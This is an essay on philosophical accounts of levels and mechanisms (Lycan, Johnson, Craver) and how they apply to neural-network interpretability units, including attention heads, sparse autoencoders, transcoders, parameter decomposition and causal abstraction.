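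The correspondence has exceptions. Haemoglobin is only a molecule, but natural selection shaped it to carry oxygen, so it has a clearer purpose than the noise the whole circulatory system makes. The example still suggests that a researcher might stop a functional analysis when the remaining jobs are so simple that describing their purposes adds nothing to a mechanical description. Lycan's view doesn't make this level more real than the others, and someone with a different question may need to continue.

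### Johnson's objection

Johnson argues that Lycan's single hierarchy mixes two relations. The first is between a physical thing and the smaller things it consists of, as a cell consists of molecules and molecules consist of atoms. The second is between different descriptions of the same physical thing. A segment of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information are one thing described in three ways, so the gene is not a component of the carrier.

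He thinks psychological capacities relate to neurons in the second way. Like Cummins, he distinguishes analysing a capacity from dividing the system that has it, and he argues that repeating the analysis never leads to cells. At some point we have to identify particular cells as the ones that carry out a particular capacity, and doing so is not another step of decomposition. People have identified the heart as the organ that pumps the blood, but Johnson points out that Lycan has no comparable physical device to identify as the face recogniser.

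Johnson therefore uses two sets of levels. Levels of organisation (organisms, cells, molecules and atoms) order things by composition and by the regular interactions among them. Levels of explanation order descriptions of the same process, and for these he uses Marr's three levels. A psychological capacity is then a high-level description of what happens mainly among cells. Johnson leaves brain areas out of the first hierarchy because he thinks that neurons interact but the areas they make up do not. This exclusion is controversial, and it makes it easier for him to say that there is nothing between the person and the cells that could be Lycan's homunculi.

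Lycan could reply that he never thought minds contain any special material. In a passage from *Mind and Cognition* that Lancaster University reproduces in its teaching material, he says that every mental token (each particular pain, for instance) is entirely physical, but that "mental characterization is not physical characterization". This answers the charge that he needs an extra substance, but it also makes his levels look like levels of description, as Johnson wants. *Functionalism, Reductionism, and Levels of Reality* discusses a similar puzzle about how one thing can reduce to another, but not the other way round, if the two are identical. It proposes distinguishing ontological levels from levels of description, whereas Lycan hoped to use only one hierarchy.

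I think he has a better reply.

In Lycan's scheme every entity has both a functional and a structural description, so each step down includes an identification as well as a decomposition. To explain the scanner, one identifies the device that does the scanning and then divides it into a light meter and a reporter. Johnson's objection depends on the assumption that identification happens only once, at the border between psychology and biology, but Lycan denies that there is only one such border. Even with a gene, a biologist can identify it with a stretch of DNA and then divide that stretch into a region that helps control when the cell uses the gene and a region that specifies a protein.

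The reply does not show that every intermediate level has a real component. Whether each level has one is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between face recognition and circulation, or between two neural networks.

### Craver's local levels

In *Levels*, Craver agrees with Johnson that Marr's levels are different descriptions of one system. He gives a separate account of levels of mechanisms, in which one activity is at a lower level than another if and only if the first is a relevant spatiotemporal part of the second.

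Containment alone would allow too many parts. One can divide a dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections, but these sections don't explain how the dog digests food. A pool player's hair is part of the player, and the player is part of the team, but the hair contributes nothing to winning the match. The muscles in the player's arm belong in an explanation of the win because they contribute to it.

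Craver's main example is an animal learning its way through a maze. As part of this activity, the brain's hippocampus forms a map of the maze. Changes in the strength of connections between cells help explain how the map forms, and the opening of certain receptor molecules helps explain those changes. These are four levels of one mechanism. They have no fixed relation to the levels of another mechanism, so it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is above or below the filtering units of the kidney. A cell in the hippocampus is not at a lower level than a kidney either, even though kidneys also consist of cells.

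On this account, two components of a mechanism are at the same level as long as neither is a component of the other. Lycan's phrase "levels of nature" suggests that everything has a place in a single set of levels, whereas Craver expects researchers to discover the levels separately for each phenomenon.

### If functions depend on perspective, do levels?

Relevance depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Craver has also argued that functions depend on the researcher's perspective. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that this is incompatible with the claim that a mechanism's levels are objective. When researchers attribute a function to a component, they select the inputs and outputs that matter. Craver and William Bechtel hold that causes act only within a level, so this selection determines which things must be at the same level. Decomposition then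 determines what lies above and below them. A different choice of function could therefore produce a different hierarchy.

Even if we look for the parts first and their functions later, choosing the parts already involves a judgement about which properties are relevant. Someone who doesn't know what a grandfather clock is for can still see its gears, weights and cabinet, but they could also divide it into left and right halves, or into wooden and metal pieces.

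The paper's example of conflicting hierarchies comes from neuroscience. In synaptic firing, one neuron sends a signal to another through a chemical connection, so the two neurons are at the same level. In ephaptic coupling, the electrical activity of a group of neurons creates a field that affects when a neuron fires. The field is at a higher level than the neurons that generate it, but at the same level as the neuron it affects. Suppose neuron a sends signals to neuron b, while b helps generate a field f that affects a. Then a and b are at the same level in the explanation of synaptic firing, but at different levels in the explanation of ephaptic coupling.

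The paper also states the conflict formally. Let F_x contain everything that is a part of x, or that x is a part of, through any number of steps. Let [x] contain everything connected to x by a chain of causal interactions. A strict hierarchy requires that, for every x,

F_x ∩ [x] = ∅,

which means that nothing can be in both sets. In the example, b is in F_f because it helps to make up the field. The field interacts with a, and a interacts with b, so b is also in [f]. Each explanation meets the requirement on its own, but the two together violate it.

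Craver can answer this example. The formal argument assumes that if f is level with a, and a is level with b, then f is level with b. In *Levels*, Craver explicitly accepts that this inference can fail, because a component can be level with both another component and one of that component's parts. His account survives, but only because "the same level" means so little in it. The paper mentions a harder case, in which a single neuron both helps to generate a field and responds to it. A whole then seems to affect its own part, unless we treat the neuron's earlier and later activity as separate events.

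Someone who thinks that functions are objective could also say that natural selection favoured synaptic firing, while ephaptic coupling is a side effect. Lycan could say this, since he bases functions on natural selection. The paper presents two responses, one from each coauthor. One is to give up objective levels, and the other is to keep looking for objective functions. On either response, which things exist, what they consist of and what they cause can all be objective, even if no single ordering into levels is.

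### An attention head at two levels

Lycan later wrote a chapter called *Homuncular functionalism meets PDP* (1991). PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, an influential approach to neural networks in the 1980s. Transformers did not exist until 2017, so applying his account to attention heads means extending it.

An attention head has four parameter matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the head attends to each position in the text. The value and output matrices determine what it then adds to the residual stream. A name mover therefore fits into a hierarchy like the one for the face recogniser.

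| Item | What it does | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit for indirect objects | Makes the model prefer "Mary" to "John" | Name movers and other heads |
| Name mover | Copies the name it attends to | Query, key, value and output matrices |
| Value and output matrices | Turn the vector at "Mary" into a higher score for "Mary" | Individual parameters |
| Individual parameter | Multiplies one number | A stored value in the computer's memory |

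The name mover is part of the structure that lets the circuit output the remaining name. Its copying is a function relative to its own matrices, which are the structure that performs it. Purposiveness also decreases towards the bottom of the table. We can reasonably ask whether a head copied the wrong name, but a parameter can't go wrong in a comparable way when it multiplies a number.

In Johnson's terms, dividing a head into matrices is a decomposition, whereas saying that the three name movers carry out the last step of the procedure is an identification. The decomposition would fail if the matrices did not together produce the head's behaviour. The identification can be incomplete even if the description of each head is correct, because other heads may do the same job, as the backup heads do when the name movers are removed. The earlier step of discarding repeated names involves several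 classes of heads, so no single device performs it. GPT-2 small thus has some of the intermediate components that Lycan's account needs, but they don't match the steps of the procedure one to one.

The last row of the table involves another identification. A processor can use the same arithmetic circuits for many neurons in turn, so an artificial neuron need not have its own place on a chip. If Craver's spatiotemporal condition required each part to have its own region of hardware, even neurons might not count as parts. It makes more sense to count something as part of a network if, like a head or a neuron, it is a separate operation in the computation with its own inputs, outputs and parameters.

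Craver's point about locality also applies to neural networks. A name mover head is at a lower level than the model's preference for "Mary" because it contributes to that preference. If it contributes nothing to arithmetic, it is not part of the mechanism for arithmetic. The "head level" of an entire model is therefore a list of architectural parts, not a level of one mechanism.

The S-inhibition heads may offer a parallel to the conflict over ephaptic coupling. They add vectors to the residual stream that direct the name movers' attention.

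In one analysis, each S-inhibition head acts on the name movers, so all these heads are at the same level. In another, the S-inhibition heads' four vectors together make up a signal about the position of "John", and this signal acts on the name movers. The signal is then at the same level as the name movers, and the four vectors are one level below.

The parallel is imperfect because the signal is just a sum of four vectors. Craver calls such a whole an aggregate and reserves "mechanism" for wholes in which the organisation of the parts matters. One could therefore drop the signal and speak of four separate influences, but there is a reason to keep it in the explanation. A head uses a nonlinear function to turn its scores into attention weights, so the combined effect of the four vectors generally differs from the sum of their separate effects.

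### Is a direction a part?

Treating the signal as a unit means treating a direction as a unit, and it is less clear that a direction is a part of anything. In the two-neuron network, the amounts of the (1, 1) and (1, −1) directions are

c1 = (h1 + h2)/2 and c2 = (h1 − h2)/2.

These amounts determine the neurons' activations, since h1 = c1 + c2 and h2 = c1 − c2. The two pairs of numbers contain the same information, and neither is a component of the other, as with Johnson's gene and its stretch of DNA. Each direction also involves both neurons, whereas each gear of a clock occupies only part of the clock.

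Something can be a part even if its boundary is unusual. Craver notes that a synapse consists of part of one cell, part of another and the gap between them, and counts as one object because of what these do together. But a direction, unlike a synapse, has no location of its own, so it seems more like a property of the whole layer.

The difference matters when researchers ablate a direction. They can set a neuron to zero without deciding what the other parts are, but the result of removing a direction can depend on which direction it is paired with. In the two-neuron network, removing (1, −1) gave an output of 6 with either pairing, but it leaves activations of (3, 3) if the other direction is (1, 1) and (6, 0) if it is (1, 0). A network that squared each activation before adding them would output 18 in the first case and 36 in the second, so the convention that directions should be perpendicular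 needs a justification.

One can sometimes rewrite a network so that a direction becomes a separate operation. This works in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, but not for most directions in an MLP's hidden layer, so there is a better case for treating neurons as parts there.

That doesn't make neurons more explanatory than directions. Craver discusses the temperature of a liquid, which depends on the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Temperature isn't one of the liquid's parts, yet it explains why a thermometer rises. A direction can explain a network's output in the same way. But there are many ways to lower an average, such as slowing every molecule a little or a few of them a lot. A researcher who ablates a direction has to choose among similar alternatives.

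## The reasons interpretability methods give for their units

Researchers usually adopt a method that comes with a kind of unit and a procedure for finding such units, rather than choosing units individually. They give three kinds of reasons for their choice. The first is that the units are easy to find, measure or change. The second is a hypothesis about how networks store information. The third is that changing a unit changes the network's behaviour as predicted.

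Choosing units for convenience alone provides no evidence about the network. A hypothesis about how the network stores information may be true even if the method based on it finds the wrong units. A successful intervention shows that the network responds to a unit, but another unit might explain the network's behaviour better, as the directions did in the two-neuron network.

### Neurons and heads

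The architecture defines neurons and attention heads, so researchers don't have to search for them. A researcher can ablate one with a few lines of code, and researchers studying the same model will agree on which unit they mean. These advantages are all practical, but using such units in an explanation also assumes that the network's separate computations correspond to the architecture's separate parts. The privileged basis of an MLP's hidden layer gives that assumption some support for neurons.

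Interventions on attention heads can succeed for one behaviour, as the name movers in GPT-2 small show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) accept such results in *Circuit Tracing* but look for other units because heads and neurons are often polysemantic. They say, however, that one could run most of their method on MLP neurons and still learn something useful.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but think it is needlessly long. Their objection assumes that a shorter description exists, with units that each do one thing.

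### Superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network needs to keep track of three properties of the input. It could give each property a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first property is present, the activations are (1, 0). Later parts of the network can test for each property by taking the dot product of the activations with that property's direction. This gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zero, so the network detects only the first property. If the first two properties are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the tests give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both properties register at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and nothing registers. The arrangement therefore works well only when the properties rarely occur together.

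Elhage and colleagues studied a toy model that does this. It compresses a list of properties x with a matrix W and is trained to recover the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). If most properties are absent from most inputs, the columns of W often form a regular polygon, like the triangle above. The superposition hypothesis is that large networks store information in the same way and so represent more properties than they have neurons. This would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, like the first neuron in the example, whose activation changes with all three properties.

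### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. In its standard form, it turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature amounts f, and then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + e), x̂ = Df + d.

The matrices E and D and the vectors e and d are parameters that the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more columns than neurons. Training minimises

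L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. Without it, the autoencoder could set every feature to zero. The second term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature amounts, weighted by λ. The columns of D must have a fixed length. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a feature's amount and doubling the length of its direction.

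The superposition hypothesis motivates the penalty. When there are more directions than neurons, many combinations of features rebuild the same activations equally well. If few properties are present in any one input, the network seems more likely to use the combination with the fewest active features. The penalty adds up how active the features are instead of counting the active ones, because the count changes in jumps and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Penalizing the sum also tends to make the feature activations too small.

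This reasoning assumes that the network represents each property as a direction, that few properties are present at once, and that the sparsest description matches the one the network uses. The two-neuron network shows how the last assumption can fail. Its activations for x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 are (4, 2), or 3 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1). If we scale these directions to length 1, the amounts are 4.24 and 1.41, and the penalty is 5.66λ. A single feature in the direction of (4, 2) can rebuild the same activations with an amount of 4.47, for a penalty of 4.47λ. If this input is common, training will favour the single feature, although the network processes the input like any other.

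Interventions provide independent evidence for some features. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2024 analysis in which strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge led a language model to fixate on the bridge. The model evidently responds to that direction, but the result provides little evidence about the other features in the dictionary.

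### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how an MLP computes the next ones. Transcoders, introduced in 2024, have a similar form, but they read an MLP's input and predict its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained them on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and how easily people could interpret the features.

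Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The loss again has two terms:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i).

Here y_ℓ is the real output of the MLP at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction. The amount of feature i is a_i, and d_i joins all its output directions into one vector. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, at a rate that c controls, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of the active features than a plain sum would be. Multiplying by the length of d_i prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions.

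Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model. When they replaced all the MLPs with the largest transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out obvious continuations.

To explain a single prompt, researchers add the remaining errors back to the replacement model and fix the attention weights and layer-normalisation scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the original model's output. Its features affect one another linearly, apart from an activation threshold, so one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between tokens, features, errors and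 possible outputs. Deleting the less important parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these contribute to features for writing "DAG".

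Holding the attention weights fixed makes the effects easy to calculate, but it means the graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. The word "National" has very little influence in the example's graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

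Adding back the errors guarantees an exact match on the output for any set of features, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by changing activations along a feature's direction and observing the effect on other features and the output. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

### A sparse description of the wrong computation

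Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can misdescribe a network whose workings we know completely. The network replaces each number in a list by its absolute value, which takes two ReLU neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a feature that responds to p and outputs p, while its ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p. This lowers the sparsity penalty because describing p now takes one active feature instead of three. But the network itself does not treat p differently from other lists.

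The difference shows on inputs close to p. Suppose the special feature's amount is ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2). For p this is 1, and the output is correct. If x1 falls to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers. The special feature's amount also falls to 0.9, so the transcoder outputs 0.9 for all three. Someone who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

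Olah proposes to fix this by penalising differences in how the transcoder and the network respond to small changes in their inputs. In this example, the penalty removed the special feature, although some of the ordinary ones remained slightly wrong. He describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't think the responses should match perfectly in a network with superposition.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model of Boolean logic, cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a circuit with several successive steps as a sum of single-step circuits. The outputs match, but the explanation leaves out the intermediate steps, which are usually what researchers want to learn from a circuit.

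### Dividing up the parameters

Braun and colleagues propose dividing a network's parameters instead of its activations. They think it natural to look for mechanisms in the parameters because training stores what the network learns there. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers, but a single vector of parameters could still contain the whole mechanism. Deleting this vector should leave the output unchanged on inputs unrelated to the sky.

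Their method is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It looks for parameter components that add up to the network's parameters, of which as few as possible are needed for any one input, and which are each as simple as possible. Training pursues these three aims together:

1. It adjusts the components so that their sum approaches the network's parameters.
2. For each batch of inputs, it estimates how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the largest contributors and trains them to reproduce the original output.
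3. It penalises components in use that span more layers than necessary or whose matrices have a high rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction of its input and writes along a single direction of its output.

In the example with three properties and two neurons, the natural components are three copies of W, each with all but one column set to zero. They add up to W, and if only the first property is present, the other two components multiply zeros and have no effect. Braun and colleagues tested a version with five properties and two dimensions. The components APD learned pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of W (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring matrices, can find at most two components here.

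A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also partly computed a second function. Braun and colleagues then ablated half of the components at random. The error rose only a little if they spared the components for the active inputs, and a lot if they didn't. When they spread the 50 neurons over two layers, more of the components mixed functions.

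In these toy models, researchers can compare the results with known mechanisms, but they still have to decide what the true mechanisms are. In the five-property case, Braun and colleagues call the columns of W only "reasonable candidates".

The two-neuron network shows that several decompositions can meet APD's requirements. One component could send (x1, x1) to the neurons and another (x2, −x2), which add up to the original (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). The second component never affects the output, because its two contributions cancel. Alternatively, one component could send (2 × x1, 0) and the other (x2 − x1, x1 − x2). These have the same sum, and the second again never affects the output. All four components have rank one. This is the earlier problem of whether to pair (1, −1) with (1, 1) or with (1, 0), now in terms of parameters. In practice, APD's penalty would favour (x1, x1), because it estimates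 rank from the size of a component's effect and (2 × x1, 0) is a longer vector. This preference has nothing to do with what the network outputs.

### Ablating the parameters in every combination

APD required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), this version uses rank-one components and learns to predict which of them matter on a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a complete language model.

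VPD writes each of the network's matrices as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. The pieces are rank-one partly for convenience, since storing each component as a full set of parameters would take as much memory as the whole model. A second network predicts the causal importance of each subcomponent at each token position, as a number g from 0 to 1. The method may multiply the subcomponent by any number between g and 1, so it must leave the subcomponent unchanged if g is 1 and can remove it partly or completely if g is 0.

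Training keeps the importances low while requiring the output to stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of these changes. There are too many combinations to test, so VPD tries some at random and searches for the ones that change the output most. This search makes the method adversarial. A further penalty discourages subcomponents from being important on many inputs, because otherwise a single rank-one piece can serve two unrelated purposes.

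Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output by 3, so VPD would count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a case in which testing only one combination is badly misleading. For each training input, someone could invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that input, then add one more component so that they all sum to the network's parameters. Every input would need exactly one component and the sum would be exact, so the decomposition would look ideal by those two measures. But it would be just a lookup table, which could be built without examining the inside of the network. Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination rules it out, because the components for other inputs would interfere if some of them were left in.

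Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and divided 24 of its matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use, and on average 205 had some causal importance at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicts text when different sets of subcomponents are kept. The last column gives the percentage of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

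| What remains | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss rises by less than a tenth when only about 2% of the subcomponents remain, but the same change looks much larger in the last column. For comparison, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features gave an equivalent of 10%, although this measure may not be comparable between models.

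The decomposition does not yet meet the requirement that motivated the method. The difference between the two models' outputs (their KL divergence) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since a search can exploit random interference from parts of the network that otherwise hardly matter, but they have no settled view of how much robustness is enough. The argument about the lookup table therefore supports the requirement more than it supports this decomposition.

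VPD gave a better balance between sparsity and prediction loss than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but not when both were trained for the same objective. VPD was still less sensitive to a mismatch between how it was trained and how it was tested.

In layer 1, several attention heads attend to recent tokens. One of them pays most of its attention to the previous token, so a researcher who used heads as units would probably call it a previous token head. VPD found a pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, that extend across the heads. Removing their interaction destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Treating heads as the units would therefore divide one computation into several, at least in this model.

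Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method worked better and had fewer side effects when given 947 training examples. They had chosen a task that seemed to involve few subcomponents, so the result shows only that such edits are possible.

A successful VPD decomposition would give a short list of the parameters that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short list is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. A few parameters could interact in a complicated way through the network's nonlinear functions, and the list would not show how.

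### Fillers and roles

While sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition rest on general assumptions about networks, McCoy and colleagues start from what a task requires. To understand "cats chase dogs", a network has to represent which animal is doing the chasing. Adding one vector for each word isn't enough, because "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

They use an idea from cognitive science called tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each element of a structure is a filler, and its position is a role. The network combines the vectors for a filler and its role by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a matrix. The representation of the whole structure is

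W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i and r_i are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ is this multiplication, and W and b turn the sum into a vector of the right size. For example, let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the sum for "cats chase dogs" is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while for "dogs chase cats" the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

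Smolensky offered this as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues propose that ordinary networks learn it through training, and they test the idea with a procedure called DISCOVER. A researcher chooses a set of roles, and the procedure fits the vectors, W and b so that the formula approximates the network's activations. The researcher then replaces those activations with the formula's output and checks whether the network still gives the right answer.

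Researchers can try several sets of roles, so experiments can show the theory to be wrong. In ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, roles based on a letter's position from both ends gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. Roles based only on position from the right did nearly as well, but those based only on position from the left did poorly, as did a version that ignored position. The 729 roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than the 21 based on position from both ends, so the number of adjustable vectors doesn't explain the success. In other networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, the version without positions worked well.

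McCoy and colleagues then studied the language model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced its activations for the changing part of each prompt, at every layer, with vectors from the formula. In the best version of the formula, each token's vector also represents all the tokens before it, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

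However, a program had already analysed each prompt and assigned the roles, so the formula may have supplied information that the model's activations lacked. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Roles based on position from both ends can substitute for roles based on position from the left, so a good approximation doesn't show which ones the network uses. McCoy and colleagues set out to show that networks have some structure of this kind and don't claim to have identified which one.

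Their interventions avoid part of this problem because they start from the model's own activations. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtract the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and add the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of change, such interventions succeeded about 90% of the time on average. Because DISCOVER fits the formula only to the activations, this success is stronger evidence than it would be for distributed alignment search, which trains its units to make interventions succeed.

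A network might still pass these tests by storing "cats as subject" as a single item, with no separate vectors for the word and the role. To check this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If the network stored each pair as a single item, the formula could place the letters from the omitted pairs only by chance, and with three such letters it would be right one time in six. In most of the networks they tested, the formula did much better than chance on lists with several omitted pairs, although a transformer trained to interleave letters was an exception. A dictionary with one feature for each pair could describe the same activations, but it would give no reason to expect the formula to work on pairs left out of the fitting.

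## Testing a high-level description against a network

Wang and colleagues propose a procedure for GPT-2 small that mentions no heads or neurons: find the names, discard any that repeat, and output the one that remains. To test it, a researcher has to say which parts of the network correspond to each step and predict what will happen if the result of a step is changed. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of such tests that works with any kind of unit, including heads, neurons and directions.

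### Matching interventions

In this theory, a high-level model is a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, which they do if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. An obvious high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and an output that is "yes" when the two variables have the same value.

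A map then links each variable to a group of units and specifies which activations stand for which value. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Both neurons are at zero if the inputs are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The map can therefore translate equal activations as "same" and unequal ones as "different", although neither neuron is enough by itself.

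An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and ignores the rule that normally computes it. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the high-level model under ω(i).

The map τ translates the network's states into values of the high-level variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state with τ should give the same result as translating the intervention with ω and then applying it to the high-level model.

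Most experiments use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have on another input. The input being processed is called the base, and the other input is called the source. In the network, this intervention is the same as patching. An ordinary patching experiment tests only whether the output changes, but here the high-level model must predict what the output will be.

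### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose a network holds a, b and c in three units and outputs their sum. Under Model 1, the network computes a + b first and then adds c. Under Model 2, it computes b + c first and then adds a. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 7).

| Units replaced | Activations | Network's output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | (4, 5, 3) | 12 | Model 1: (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 |
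| Last two | (1, 5, 7) | 13 | Model 2: 1 + (5 + 7) = 13 |

Both predictions are correct, and both models would pass the same test with any other numbers. If the source is (a′, b′, c′), replacing the first two units gives a′ + b′ + c, as model 1 predicts when its variable a + b takes the source's value. Replacing the last two gives a + b′ + c′, as model 2 predicts.

A network with two units might hold a + b in the first and c in the second. Their activations are (3, 3) for the base and (9, 7) for the source. Replacing the first unit's activation gives 12, as model 1 predicts. Model 2 still predicts 13, but replacing the second gives 10, and replacing both gives 16. Replacing activations along directions instead of whole units doesn't help, because the activations don't represent b separately from a, so nothing in them corresponds to b + c.

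The test can thus rule out a description, so it is more demanding than checking that the outputs agree. But a description that passes is not necessarily the only correct one. The three-unit network adds all three numbers in one step, without adding either pair first, so there may be no further fact about which description is correct.

### Learning which directions to swap

In the three-unit network, the units to replace are obvious, but in a trained network the value of a variable may be spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for the two-pairs task found no groups of neurons that matched the high-level variables. Rotating the axes of a layer was enough to reveal the variables.

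Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the method, which can be set out in four steps:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level variable, a layer, and the number k of directions to swap.
2. For a base and a source input with activations h and h′, the method computes z = Wh and z′ = Wh′. The rows of the matrix W are perpendicular directions of length 1.
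3. It replaces the first k numbers in z with those in z′, turns the result back into activations with the inverse of W, and runs the rest of the network.
4. It compares the output with the one the high-level model gives under the same interchange, and adjusts W by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

In the two-neuron network from the beginning, the output is twice x1. Let the base be x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, with activations (4, 2), and the source x1 = 5 and x2 = 2, with activations (7, 3). Giving x1 its source value should produce an output of 10. Swapping the first neuron produces 9 and swapping the second produces 7, but swapping the component along (1, 1) changes the activations to (6, 4), for an output of 10. With k = 1, the search would find this direction. The other direction would be (1, −1), because the method requires perpendicular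 directions.

Researchers measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of test interventions in which the network's top output matches the high-level model's prediction. They test on input pairs that were not used to fit W, because the search selects directions that make interventions succeed on the pairs used for fitting.

A high score can still be misleading. Sutter and colleagues cite other researchers' work showing that swapping a direction can change behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the variable of interest. Defenders of the method replied that this result may reflect how the critics evaluated it, and that the objection depends on which definition of causation one uses.

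### What a flexible map can do

Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Suppose someone claims that the three-unit network starts by multiplying a and b. Their high-level model computes p = ab and then outputs p + (a + b + c − ab), which is a roundabout but correct way to add the three numbers. In the example, p is 2 for the base and 20 for the source. If p is given its source value while the rest of the expression stays at 4, its base value, the output should be 24.

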